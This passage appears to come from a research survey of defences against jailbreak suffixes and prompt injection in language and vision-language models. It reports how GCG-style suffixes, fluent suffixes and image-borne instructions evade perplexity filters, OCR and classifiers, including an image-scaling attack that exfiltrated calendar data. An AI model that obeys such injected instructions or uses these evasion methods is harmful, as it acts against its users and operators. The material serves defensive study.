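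The prompt would score about 20 without the suffix, so the suffix barely changes the overall score. Even a 20-token question dilutes the same suffix enough to lower the overall score to about 245, which is within the range of the plain AdvBench requests.

Defenders therefore score short stretches of text. The filter in *LatentBreak* (2025) slides a window of $W = 10$ tokens along the prompt and keeps the highest score:

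$$\text{MaxPPL}_W(x) = \max_j \exp\left(-\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=j}^{j+W-1}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

This filter cut the success of GCG and three other attacks to nearly zero. One of them was AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts. Whole AutoDAN prompts scored only 12 to 270 in the AdvBench comparison, so checking each window separately presumably caught odd passages that the average had hidden.

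Windows also make false positives more likely, because one unusual name, part number or line of code can raise the perplexity of a short stretch of text. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested their filters on ordinary instructions. The whole-prompt version flagged 6.3% of them on average, and the windowed version 8.9%. On Guanaco-7B, an open model from 2023, the windowed version flagged 16%. The researchers considered refusing about one in ten legitimate requests unacceptable, and suggested sending flagged prompts to a second defence instead. Alon and Kamfonas, who also proposed a perplexity filter in 2023, found that perplexity alone could produce many false positives, according to the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024).

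The filter takes little computation. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that a model computes token probabilities anyway, so a careful implementation may add no computation. An operator who cannot see a rented model's probabilities can score prompts with a small open model instead. In Google's tests on Gemini 1.5, the filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings but poorly against one that produces readable text.

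### Splitting and rewriting the prompt

A defender can alter a suspicious prompt instead of rejecting it. Retokenisation keeps the words but splits them into different tokens. A tokeniser normally starts from single characters and merges them into longer pieces according to a fixed list. The defence skips a random share of the merges, so that "studying" may become "study" and "ing". It relies on the adversarial suffix needing an exact sequence of tokens. Models cope fairly well with ordinary text split this way, probably because their training data contain many misspelled and broken-up words.

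Retokenisation had mixed results in 2023. When Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues skipped 40% of the tokeniser's merges, GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna-7B and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco-7B, but rose from 70% to 78% on Falcon-7B. Retokenisation also raised Vicuna's rate of compliance with harmful requests that had no suffix from 6% to 11%. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse only when the text is split in the normal way. An operator who rents a model usually sends plain text and has no control over how the provider splits it.

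Paraphrasing also changes the words. A second language model rewrites the prompt, and the main model receives only the new version. This relies on the suffix having no meaning that a rewriter would preserve. The table shows how often three open models complied with harmful requests when GPT-3.5 rewrote the prompts.

| Model | With suffix | With suffix, then paraphrased | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
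| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It did little for Alpaca because a faithful paraphrase of a harmful request is still harmful, and Alpaca answered 95% of the harmful requests even without a suffix. The small drop for Alpaca came from GPT-3.5, which did the paraphrasing and sometimes refused to rewrite a harmful request.

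The rewriting also lowered the quality of ordinary answers by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. Part of the loss may come from cases where GPT-3.5 answered the instruction instead of rewriting it. With a VLM, a rewriter that receives only the text also cannot tell what "the one on the left" refers to and may distort the question. An attacker with the rewriter's weights can also target it directly. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues constructed an input that made Llama-2-7B-chat return all ten tokens of an adversarial string when asked for a paraphrase.

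### Voting over altered copies

GCG suffixes often stop working when a few of their characters change. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, turned this fragility into a defence. SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of the prompt and changes a random $q$% of the characters in each copy. The model answers every copy $Q_j$, and a judge, $\text{JB}$, marks each answer as harmful (1) or harmless (0). The vote is

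$$V = \mathbb{I}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\text{JB}\big(\text{LLM}(Q_j)\big) > \gamma\right]$$

where $\gamma$ is normally one half. SmoothLLM then returns one of the answers that agree with the vote. It alters the whole prompt, so it does not have to know where the suffix is or whether there is one.

Robey and colleagues also derive the probability that the vote blocks an attack. They assume that a suffix works until $k$ of its characters change and fails from then on. In their tests on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, of which the suffix made up 95. For such a prompt and $k = 5$, their formula gives these results:

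| Characters changed | Chance that one copy breaks the suffix | Chance that a vote over ten copies blocks the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 62% |
| 10% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

In theory, doubling the changes therefore turns an unreliable defence into a nearly perfect one. But the formula assumes, as *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) restates it, that every version of the suffix with $k$ or more changed characters fails, so the guarantee is void if even one such version still works.

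Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. SmoothLLM cut both rates to below 1% when it replaced random characters in more than six copies of the prompt. With only two copies, the rates fell to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a language model writes readable, persuasive prompts, on Vicuna and GPT-4, because a persuasive argument remains persuasive with a few typing errors.

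SmoothLLM generates an answer for every copy of the prompt, and its random character changes make ordinary questions harder to understand. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes this trade-off as unfavourable and replaces the random characters with changes that preserve the prompt's meaning.

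### Testing the filters on a vision-language model

*GhostPrompt* (Zeng, Ye and colleagues, July 2026) tested several text defences on MiniGPT-4. In its scenario, an attacker shares a useful-looking prompt template online with an adversarial suffix at the end. A user who copies the template and adds a picture gets the attacker's fixed reply instead of an answer. To make one suffix work with any picture, the researchers optimised it against images they had altered to make the attack as hard as possible. For four target replies, "Yes", "too late", "I'm sorry" and "This image is in black", the attack succeeded in 57% to 64% of attempts on MiniGPT-4.

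The tests covered retokenisation, a perplexity filter, a warning and a trained detector. The warning is an instruction before the prompt that tells the model to ignore malicious content. It relies on the model treating the suffix as malicious, which is plausible for a hidden command but less so for a string with no clear meaning. The detector is a classifier trained on labelled examples of attacks and ordinary prompts, so it relies on new suffixes resembling the attacks in its training data.

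The table shows success rates under three of these defences and the average perplexity of the attack prompts. TAP, PAIR, BAP and AutoDAN produce text with low perplexity. "Multi-image GCG" is a version of GCG that Zeng and colleagues optimised on several pictures at once.

| Attack | Warning | Retokenisation | Perplexity filter | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 42.9% | 39.8% | 43.3% | 27 |
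| PAIR | 39.5% | 40.0% | 40.2% | 32 |
| BAP, text part only | 31.1% | 30.5% | 29.9% | 25 |
| AutoDAN | 29.8% | 31.5% | 31.4% | 41 |
| DeGCG | 34.2% | 35.6% | 10.2% | 3,012 |
| Multi-image GCG | 28.0% | 29.6% | 7.1% | 3,131 |
| Transferred GCG | 27.4% | 29.5% | 5.9% | 3,243 |
| PGD-BERT | 28.1% | 25.8% | 9.2% | 3,115 |
| GhostPrompt | 58.2% | 54.2% | 12.7% | 865 |
| GhostPrompt with a modified prompt | 56.1% | 53.9% | 45.9% | 49 |

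Zeng and colleagues report that the warning and retokenisation each reduced GhostPrompt's success rate by less than 10%. The perplexity filter was far more effective, reducing the success rate to 12.7%. But after a simple change to the prompt, the average perplexity fell from 865 to 49 and the success rate rose back to 45.9%.

That recovery probably reflects a weakness in whole-prompt scoring more than in perplexity filters in general. The change lowered the overall score without making the suffix more fluent, so a filter that scores 10-token windows might still catch it, though Zeng and colleagues did not test one.

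What a filter catches also depends on its threshold. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) tested a filter with a threshold of 1,000, following Alon and Kamfonas, and a prompt with GhostPrompt's average perplexity would pass that filter even without the change. Perplexity also depends on which model does the scoring, so operators need to set the threshold using their own traffic, scored with their own model, rather than copy one from a paper.

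The detector was a fine-tuned text classifier from the security company Protect AI. It flagged some of the GhostPrompt prompts, but its detection rate fell when the suffix was shorter or more fluent. Both changes reduce the amount of unusual text available to the classifier.

Zeng and colleagues also say that perplexity filtering has an unacceptably high false positive rate, but they cite earlier work on AutoDAN for this and don't measure the rate themselves. The 2023 figures of 6% to 9% are a better guide, though they come from text-only models and general instructions. The rate might be lower for questions about pictures, which tend to be short and plain, but it would be higher for users who paste in code or text in several languages.

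The study has other limits. All four models that Zeng and colleagues attacked date from 2023, and they report that the attack works less well on commercial models such as GPT-4V. In their main tests, the attacker also had full access to the target model. GhostPrompt was much weaker on LLaVA-1.5-7B. It succeeded on only 32% to 36% of attempts for the same four replies, little better than older methods, which reached up to 33%.

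Some of the successes with the target reply "yes" could have occurred without any attack, because "yes" is often the correct answer to a question such as whether a picture contains a bicycle. The study gives no rate for prompts without a suffix. However, GhostPrompt did nearly as well with "too late", which is rarely a sensible answer to a question about a picture, so coincidence is unlikely to explain most of the successes. The study also does not show that GhostPrompt could make a model produce harmful content.

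### Why one suffix works on many prompts

Whether perplexity filters remain useful depends on why universal suffixes work. If a suffix had to be gibberish to work, the filters would be hard to evade.

How well a suffix transfers to other requests varies widely between models. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) analysed more than 1,000 GCG suffixes on the open model Gemma 2, each optimised for a single request. Most worked on more than 2% of the harmful test requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) reused GCG suffixes on unrelated requests to Mistral-7B and succeeded 51.3% of the time. Neither the topic of the request nor the amount of optimisation behind the suffix made much difference.

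Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside the model. They generated 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful questions, and tried them on the other questions. They then measured how far a suffix moves the model's internal state away from refusal. The refusal direction $v$ is the average internal state for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. Earlier work had shown that adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and that subtracting it reduces refusals of harmful ones. If $a_p$ is the internal state for a prompt and $a_{p+s}$ the state after adding a suffix, the push away from refusal is

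$$\Delta = \langle a_p, v \rangle - \langle a_{p+s}, v \rangle$$

On all four models, transfer succeeded more often when the push was larger. An increase of one standard deviation in $\Delta$ multiplied the odds of success by between 3.6 and 35, depending on the model. The similarity between the new question and the one for which GCG had found the suffix mattered little by comparison, since an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds by at most 1.9.

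These are correlations, but Ball and colleagues also ran an experiment on Llama-3.2-1B. When they optimised suffixes for a larger push, the success rate across prompts rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. The increase fits their account, but the rates are so low that it has little practical importance.

AnchorRep provides stronger evidence of a common internal cause. Wertheizer and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B so that its internal representations of harmful prompts no longer resembled those of a second model, and added training terms to preserve its ordinary answers. Although they used no adversarial suffixes in training, the success rate of reused suffixes fell from 51.3% to 1.8%. This drop would be surprising if the suffixes relied on many unrelated mechanisms.

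An adversarial suffix works because of its effect on the model's internal state, and it is usually gibberish because the search that produces it ignores fluency. Fluent text with the same effect should work just as well if an attacker can find it.

### Whether gibberish will remain a warning sign

In 2023, finding such text looked difficult. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues made GCG search for low perplexity as well as compliance, but it struggled to achieve both. At the strongest fluency setting at which the attack still had some effect, only about 20% of suffixes passed the windowed filter. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the share to 32%. They warned that better search methods might change these results.

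Newer attacks can make suffixes more fluent with less loss of success. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reports suffixes, adapted to a perplexity filter, with much lower perplexity than ordinary prompts. GhostPrompt's search includes a term that rewards fluent text. Removing this term changed the success rate by less than 2 percentage points on three VLMs, although the suffixes found with the term still had high perplexity.

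Suffixes have also become shorter. Those in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) average about three tokens, compared with 20 for the methods it was tested against, and many are ordinary phrases. Ordinary phrases contain no improbable stretch of text for a windowed filter to detect. They work through their meaning, so a paraphrase that preserves the meaning of the request may also preserve the attack. When SmoothLLM changes 10% of the characters, it alters about nine in a 95-character GCG suffix but only one or two in a 15-character phrase, which will often remain readable.

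Attacks written in fluent text do not need a suffix. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on 3,000 attack records in which the harmful request was worded as natural text. The filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, and 346 of the attacks succeeded.

High perplexity is therefore good evidence of an attack by GCG or a similar method, but low perplexity does little to show that a prompt is safe. A windowed filter is still worth running because it takes little compute and stops suffixes that people copy from public sources. Sending flagged prompts to a paraphraser, as Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest, would also do less harm than refusing them when the filter is wrong.

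A filter that judges the content of a text doesn't depend on its style. *Logit-Gap Steering* used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to check the answers of 13 models under three suffix attacks. The classifier reduced GCG's success rate from 64.7% to 8.5%, and it blocked between 52% and 56% of responses for each attack. Operators can also use a classifier to check the prompt before the model answers.

Attackers may then target the classifier itself. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) attacked Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Developers use Jev for tasks such as screening content and detecting jailbreaks. It could filter text for a VLM, though it is not one itself. Common prompt injections, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, changed none of its correct answers in 10,240 paired tests.

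Optimised suffixes worked much better. Liu and colleagues found one suffix for each of nine datasets, and these changed Jev's answer on 114 of 264 documents not used in the search (43%). The suffixes were 10 to 27 tokens long, consisted mostly of ordinary words, and contained no command. One suffix found on research papers changed 90% to 100% of the answers in five other tasks, including questions about news and patents. In a separate safety test, a short note made Jev label 9 of 30 unsafe records of AI agents' actions as safe.

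A filter that looks for commands would miss these suffixes, and a perplexity filter might too. Liu and colleagues also warned Jev to treat the text as untrusted and ignore any instructions in it, but this did not weaken the five suffixes that followed the most common pattern. However, the suffixes depended on particular words in a particular order. Across the nine datasets, no altered version changed more than 4% of the answers, so paraphrasing the text or randomly changing words before it reaches the classifier might stop them.

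## Checking the words inside the image

Instructions written in a picture get past both an image cleaner and a prompt filter, and current VLMs read them well. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) overlaid instructions on images, and most models detected them more than 80% of the time.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, measured how much less effective a text defence is when the text is in an image. They disguised harmful requests as set-theory problems and defended Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with SAGE, a prompt that tells the model to check every request for harm. SAGE cut the attack's success rate from 54% to 4% when the disguised requests were typed. When the same text was in an image, the success rate was 34% without SAGE and 33% with it.

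The defender can close this gap by turning the image's contents into text. Optical character recognition (OCR) extracts the lettering, and a captioning model describes the rest. The defender then adds both to the typed prompt and runs the text filter on the combined text, since each part may look harmless alone. If the input passes the filter, the defender labels the extracted text as untrusted before the model receives it.

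A filter based on meaning is better suited to checking text extracted from images than a perplexity filter, which would miss fluent instructions and might flag harmless documents because of OCR errors and table fragments.

### Extracting the text and marking it as untrusted

In *Repeat-After-Me* (September 2026), Chen, Tsai and colleagues tested OCR against an attack that prints one extra line on a scanned document. The user asks an ordinary question about the document, but the line is meant to make the model call a software tool the user never asked for, such as one that pays a bill. An attempt counted as a success only if the model called the tool the attacker intended with exactly the right arguments. For each of 100 documents, an attacking language model tried up to 1,600 versions of the line on the undefended target model.

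Chen and colleagues then showed the resulting images to the same models with defences in place. In the three OCR defences, a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, extracts the text, and the main model receives this text together with the prompt and the original image. Filtered OCR leaves out anything that GPT-5-mini classifies as an injection. A second version adds a warning to ignore instructions that appear only in the image. The third passes on all the text, including the injection, and states before and after it that the text is untrusted data and that the model should not follow instructions inside it.

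| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Instruction to treat words in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution and enlarging again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Filtered OCR | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| Filtered OCR with a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Unfiltered OCR, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

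Averaged over the three models, the attack succeeded 34% of the time when the OCR text was filtered and 11% when it was left unfiltered but marked as untrusted. Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference. The likely reason is that the model still receives the original image. Filtering removes the injected line from the transcript but leaves it in the image, with no warning to disregard it. The marked transcript repeats the line with a warning not to follow it.

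The other results also suggest that the label matters more than the deletion. Adding the warning to filtered OCR cut its average from 34% to 17%, and an instruction to treat words in images as data reached 20% without OCR. However, the two OCR versions differ in both filtering and labelling, and no test separated the two effects. Each figure also comes from 100 attempts, so the difference between 3% and 6% on Opus could be chance.

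The two pixel treatments worked unevenly. Halving the resolution nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.5, but it still succeeded 57% of the time on Gemini, probably because Gemini reads small print better. When Chen and colleagues printed the injected line in 8-pixel type, it succeeded 5% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 76% on Gemini. Shrinking the image enough to make the injected line illegible will also damage any small print the user is asking about.

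All of these attack success rates with defences are probably too low, because the attacker optimised the images against models with no defence. The tests also don't show how much the defences reduce accuracy on ordinary questions.

A defender can also remove the words from the picture. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) proposes this for body-worn cameras, where an attacker can put up a sign in the camera's view. Its defence, TaCo-Guard, finds text with OCR, has a language model rate from 0 to 1 how likely each piece is to be a malicious instruction, and blurs the high-scoring regions before the VLM receives the picture. Street names and shop signs stay readable. If the scorer is right, the VLM never receives the instruction, whereas filtering only the OCR text leaves it visible in the original image.

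Labelling is especially important because extraction can make an injection stronger. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) hid commands in documents and gave the documents to the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. The commands told the model to add a marker to its answer or change the answer's format. Qwen obeyed 1.11% of them when given an image of the page, 41.80% when given an OCR transcript, and 70.96% when given the original text. The transcript's spelling mistakes did little to protect the model.

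Qwen followed the instructions in these transcripts even though its system prompt labeled the document as untrusted. A label that works well on the largest commercial models may therefore be much less effective on a small open one, so operators should test it on the model they use.

### Answering from a caption

Harmful requests can also depend on the objects in a picture, which OCR does not describe. A caption describes them and lets the model answer without seeing the image. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this idea in ECSO, short for "Eyes Closed, Safety On". They found that a VLM retains the safety training of its underlying language model, but that an image can suppress it. On 1,110 harmful questions paired with harmless pictures, four of the five open models they tested gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time. Without the pictures, all five did so nearly every time.

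ECSO uses the same VLM, $F$, for up to four steps. With $v$ as the image, $x$ as the question, $\varnothing$ as an empty image input and each $P$ as a prompt template, they are

$$\tilde{y} = F(v, x), \qquad s = F(v, P_{\text{det}}(x, \tilde{y}))$$

$$c = F(v, P_{\text{trans}}(x)), \qquad y = F(\varnothing, P_{\text{gen}}(c, x))$$

The model first answers normally, which gives $\tilde{y}$, and then classifies that answer as harmful or harmless, which gives $s$. If the answer is classified as harmless, the user receives $\tilde{y}$. Otherwise the model writes a caption $c$ of the parts of the image relevant to the question, and answers again using only the caption and the question.

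On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ECSO raised the share of harmless answers from 48.1% to 90.3% for images that consist of harmful words, and from 48.8% to 86.4% for images that combine words with a picture. The figures without ECSO are averages of the paper's results for eight categories of harm. The averages printed in the paper, 31.7% and 32.1%, do not match those results. Part of the gain comes from the final prompt, which asks for a harmless and ethical answer. With ECSO, the model gave harmless answers more often for both kinds of image than for plain text versions of the questions, where 81.9% of its answers were harmless.

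The self-check wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.6% of ordinary questions, depending on the model and benchmark. A false alarm does little harm because the user still gets an answer based on the caption. The method's weakness is that it relies on the model to check its own first answer. If the model misses a harmful answer, the other steps never run.

### Combining words, descriptions and prompt

*DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) describes a system of the same name that checks the image before the vision-language model answers. It analyses the image in three ways at once. A heatmap separates the regions that most affect an image-recognition network from those that have little effect on it, where an attacker might hide something. A second network cuts out the main object, and BLIP-2 reads any words in the image.

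GPT-4o then describes the heatmap regions and the cut-out object in text. DefenSee puts these descriptions, the extracted words and the user's prompt into one template, which tells the VLM to act as a security auditor. The VLM must refuse with a fixed sentence if the combination could lead to harmful content, and otherwise answer the question.

To limit unnecessary refusals, DefenSee first compares the input with small collections of known malicious and harmless examples. It runs the full check only if the similarity to a malicious example exceeds 0.72 or the best similarity to a harmless one is below 0.84. An unfamiliar but harmless request will therefore usually go through the full check.

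On MiniGPT-4, DefenSee cut the attack success rate from 45.83% to 1.70% for typographic images and from 48.63% to 0.92% for images with both a picture and words. However, it also refused 12.16% of 218 ordinary questions on MiniGPT-4 and 13.76% on LLaVA. It took about 6.7 seconds per request, compared with 5.2 seconds for the undefended model and more than 15 for ECSO.

The OCR step contributed little. Removing it raised the attack success rate for images with a picture and words only from 1.79% to 1.90%, presumably because GPT-4o's descriptions already mentioned the words. Much of the benefit may come from the instruction to look for harm. AdaShield-S, a fixed defensive prompt with no image analysis, cut the attack success rate for typographic images on MiniGPT-4 to 9.82%.

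ECSO lowered that rate only to 41.52% in the same tests. It had done much better in its original tests. For illegal activity, Gou and colleagues saw harmless answers rise from 22.7% to 96.9% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, whereas Wang, Fok and Thing saw attack success on MiniGPT-4 fall only from 30.9% to 26.8%. The difference may arise because MiniGPT-4 is worse at detecting its own harmful answers.

The scoring probably also favours DefenSee. Half of each score comes from a program that counts an answer as harmful unless it contains a standard refusal phrase. DefenSee makes the model refuse in a fixed sentence, while ECSO often produces a harmless answer that the program could count as a successful attack. The true gap is therefore likely to be smaller than the reported one. Scoring alone is unlikely to account for all of it, because the other half of each score comes from GPT-4o.

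### When a decoy image triggers the recheck

ECSO also behaves differently without an image. In August 2026, Zhang, Guan and colleagues disguised harmful requests as unfinished computer code or formal logic and sent them to five commercial models. With text alone, ECSO had almost no effect. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, requests disguised as code succeeded 83% of the time with or without it. When the researchers attached an unrelated image, the success rate under ECSO fell to 10%.

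That drop of 73 percentage points was the largest, but success rates fell by at least 20 points in eight of the ten combinations of model and disguise. On GPT-4o-mini, the success rate for requests disguised as code fell from 68% to 4%. Success changed less on Claude Sonnet 4.6, falling from 56% to 41% for formal logic. Without ECSO, the image had little effect on success, changing it by between −9 and +1 points.

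A blank white picture worked nearly as well as a photograph, so the content of the image hardly mattered. The effect also appeared on three open models with no provider moderation. Zhang, Guan and colleagues hypothesize that any image sends the request through ECSO's caption-based recheck. ECSO's steps run outside the model, so counting how often the recheck starts with and without an image would test this directly.

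Attaching an image to every request would make the models far less useful. Even without ECSO, it raised the refusal rate on 100 harmless requests from 3–22% to 20–79%, depending on the model. The researchers therefore used GPT-4.1-mini to classify each request as encoded or not, and attached the image only to those classified as encoded. The table gives results for no image, an image attached on detection, and an image attached every time. The first two columns of results are attack success rates.

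| Model | Code | Formal logic | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% / 18% / 18% | 42% / 36% / 23% | 9% / 10% / 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76% / 7% / 7% | 59% / 53% / 4% | 4% / 5% / 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 89% / 10% / 10% | 49% / 42% / 13% | 11% / 11% / 77% |

The detector removed the extra refusals almost completely, since it flagged at most 1% of harmless requests. It also caught nearly all the requests disguised as code, but missed 84% to 88% of those disguised as formal logic, which look like ordinary mathematics problems. If the detector catches a share $r$ of attacks, the expected success rate is roughly

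$$A_{\text{gated}} = r\,A_{\text{image}} + (1 - r)\,A_{\text{text}}$$

For formal logic on GPT-4o-mini, with $r = 0.14$, this gives $0.14 \times 4 + 0.86 \times 59 \approx 51\%$, close to the measured 53%. The recheck could hardly improve that result because most attacks never reached it.

The decoy starts a safety check indirectly. As a next step, Zhang, Guan and colleagues propose that operators start the check directly when text looks suspicious, without attaching an image. This would still depend on a detector that recognises more than one kind of disguise.

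Captions need the same caution as OCR transcripts, because an attacker who supplies the image can influence them. In a test with 50 requests disguised as code, an image chosen to produce a caption containing an instruction for GPT-4o-mini to comply raised the attack success rate from 6% to 24%. The rate was 78% with no defence, so the recheck still stopped most of the attacks.

### Rendering untrusted text as an image

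Qwen follows instructions in a transcript but not in a picture of the same page, which suggests the opposite approach of converting untrusted text into images. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence called Pictionary, which turns every outside document and software tool result into an image of black text on a white background. The user's request and the operator's instructions remain text.

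The approach relies on models following instructions in text more readily than instructions in images. The researchers gave six models two conflicting instructions, one as text and one in an image, such as to write about a cat and to write about a dog. The models followed the text instruction between 2 and 300 times as often as the image instruction. They could read the image instruction, since they followed it almost every time when it was the only one given.

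Zhang, Baroian and colleagues tested Pictionary on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an agent uses tools that may return injected instructions. They first used seven fixed attack templates. For the banking tasks, they also pooled attacks from two automated searches and from 144 hours of work by human experts, and counted the defense as failing on a task if any attack in the pool succeeded.

| Model | Fixed attacks, text → image | Pooled attacks, text → image |
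|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 14.3% → 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% → 0.8% | 97.6% → 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% → 0.0% | 19.0% → 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% → 7.7% | 83.3% → 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% → 12.3% | 77.8% → 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% → 49.2% | 100.0% → 97.8% |

Pictionary made a large difference on Haiku, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite still had almost no resistance to the pooled attacks. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were already fairly resistant and gained only two or three points.

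How much rendering lowers success depends on the task. On customer-service tasks, success fell by about 1 to 2 points. On 100 software-repair tasks, GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66% to 56% and Haiku from 66% to 57%, while Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 65%. Code edits must match the source exactly, so one misread character can make an otherwise correct repair fail. Rendering also raised the price of running the model, but never more than doubled it.

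In a November 2026 follow-up, Liu, Xu and colleagues tested six models on 191 documents and confirmed that rendering made the models less likely to obey commands to add a marker or change the format. On Qwen3-VL-8B, however, a command to replace the whole answer with a set phrase still worked 77.96% of the time, compared with 98.73% when given as text. Enlarging the type from 20 to 32 pixels raised that rate by more than 25 percentage points.

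An attacker who can try several wordings also overcomes much of this protection. With one attempt, a command to add a marker worked 37 points less often on Qwen as an image than as text, but with eight attempts the difference was only 3 points. When a question required Qwen to combine two passages, its accuracy score fell from 59.22 on text to 36.71 on images. Most of the other models lost little or no accuracy on such questions, so both the protection and the loss of accuracy have to be measured for each model.

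The difference between text and image injections may shrink as developers change how they train models. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues traced it to instruction tuning, the mostly text-based stage that teaches a model to follow requests. When they trained three open models on harmless instructions presented as images, injections in images succeeded 13 to 19 points more often. Training a model to operate a computer from screenshots could have the same effect.

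Rendering also seems to conflict with the finding that pictures of harmful requests can get past a model's refusals. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues reconcile the two by distinguishing refusal from obedience, and say that models do both less reliably when a request comes as an image. Turning an image into text can restore the model's refusals, which helps when the user is attempting a jailbreak, but it can also make the model more likely to obey an instruction that a stranger has planted in a document.

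Pictionary offers no protection when the untrusted material is already an image, such as a screenshot or a scanned letter. An operator can therefore reasonably take a web page that arrives as text and render it as an image, if that works for the model and task, but extract and label the words in a user's photograph.

### Text that OCR cannot read

OCR can fail on text that the VLM can still use. Cisco's *Reading Between the Pixels*, a 2026 report, describes experiments on images of harmful requests in tiny, rotated or heavily blurred type. The researchers made small pixel changes that brought each image closer to the meaning of its text, as measured by four other models. They did not need access to the target model. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 28% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for heavily blurred text and from 0% to 16% on GPT-4o for rotated text.

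The altered text was no easier for a person to read. Cisco concludes that such images could get past an OCR filter. This is plausible but less firmly established than the success rates, because the report gives no results for an actual OCR program. In the tests with rotated and small type, some failures also had nothing to do with legibility. The models could partly read the request but refused it, and the pixel changes made them comply in some of those cases.

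An empty OCR transcript is weak evidence that an image contains no instructions. A captioning model may recover words that OCR misses, and an operator can flag areas that look like lettering but yield no text, though this will also stop some blurred receipts. NVIDIA also describes attackers expressing instructions as picture puzzles or rows of emoji-like symbols. OCR can't extract a sentence from these, so the defence needs a model that can interpret the symbols.

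### Inspecting the image the model receives

Resizing an image can reveal words that were invisible in the upload, because the software calculates each new pixel from several old ones. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) shows that an attacker can arrange the original pixels so that an instruction appears only in the smaller version. A person or an OCR program that checks the full-size picture won't find the instruction.

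Trail of Bits, a security company, demonstrated this in August 2025 on several products, including Google's Gemini web interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and the agent service Genspark. In an attack on Gemini's command-line tool, an innocent-looking picture made the tool send the user's calendar data to an attacker. The tool's settings let it act without asking for confirmation. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image, so users could not see the version the model received.

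The inspected image must therefore be the one the model receives. If $S$ is the cleaning step and $R$ the resizing step, the defender should compute

$$x' = R(S(X_{\text{image}}))$$

then run OCR and captioning on $x'$ and send exactly those pixels to the model. Checking the upload before cleaning is not enough either, because a diffusion purifier can alter lettering and may make faint words clearer.

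An operator who rents a model may not control the last resizing step, because the provider can shrink the image after it arrives. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing users a preview of what the model will see. If the provider publishes the size at which it starts to resize images, the operator can set the upload limit below that size. Trail of Bits also advises requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. This safeguard still works when OCR, the caption and the filter have all missed the instruction.

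## Running both defences together

An operator who expects attacks through both the image and the text needs a defence for each. The simplest arrangement is to run an image purifier and a text defence side by side. Other systems train one part to make up for weaknesses in the other, or compare the image with the text before accepting or rejecting the request.

### Clean and pass on, or detect and reject

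A combined defence can clean every request and leave the model to decide how to respond, or it can reject the requests it identifies as attacks. If a cleaning defence wrongly treats an ordinary request as an attack, the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one, whereas a detector that makes the same mistake rejects the request. A detector passes accepted requests to the model unchanged, which preserves the quality of ordinary answers but also leaves any attack it misses intact.

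JailGuard, the detector that compares a model's answers to several altered copies of a request, can alter either the image or the text. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *BlueSuffix* that it depends heavily on the model's own safety training. This is probably because JailGuard looks for a model refusing some copies and answering others, so it has no signal to detect if the model answers them all.

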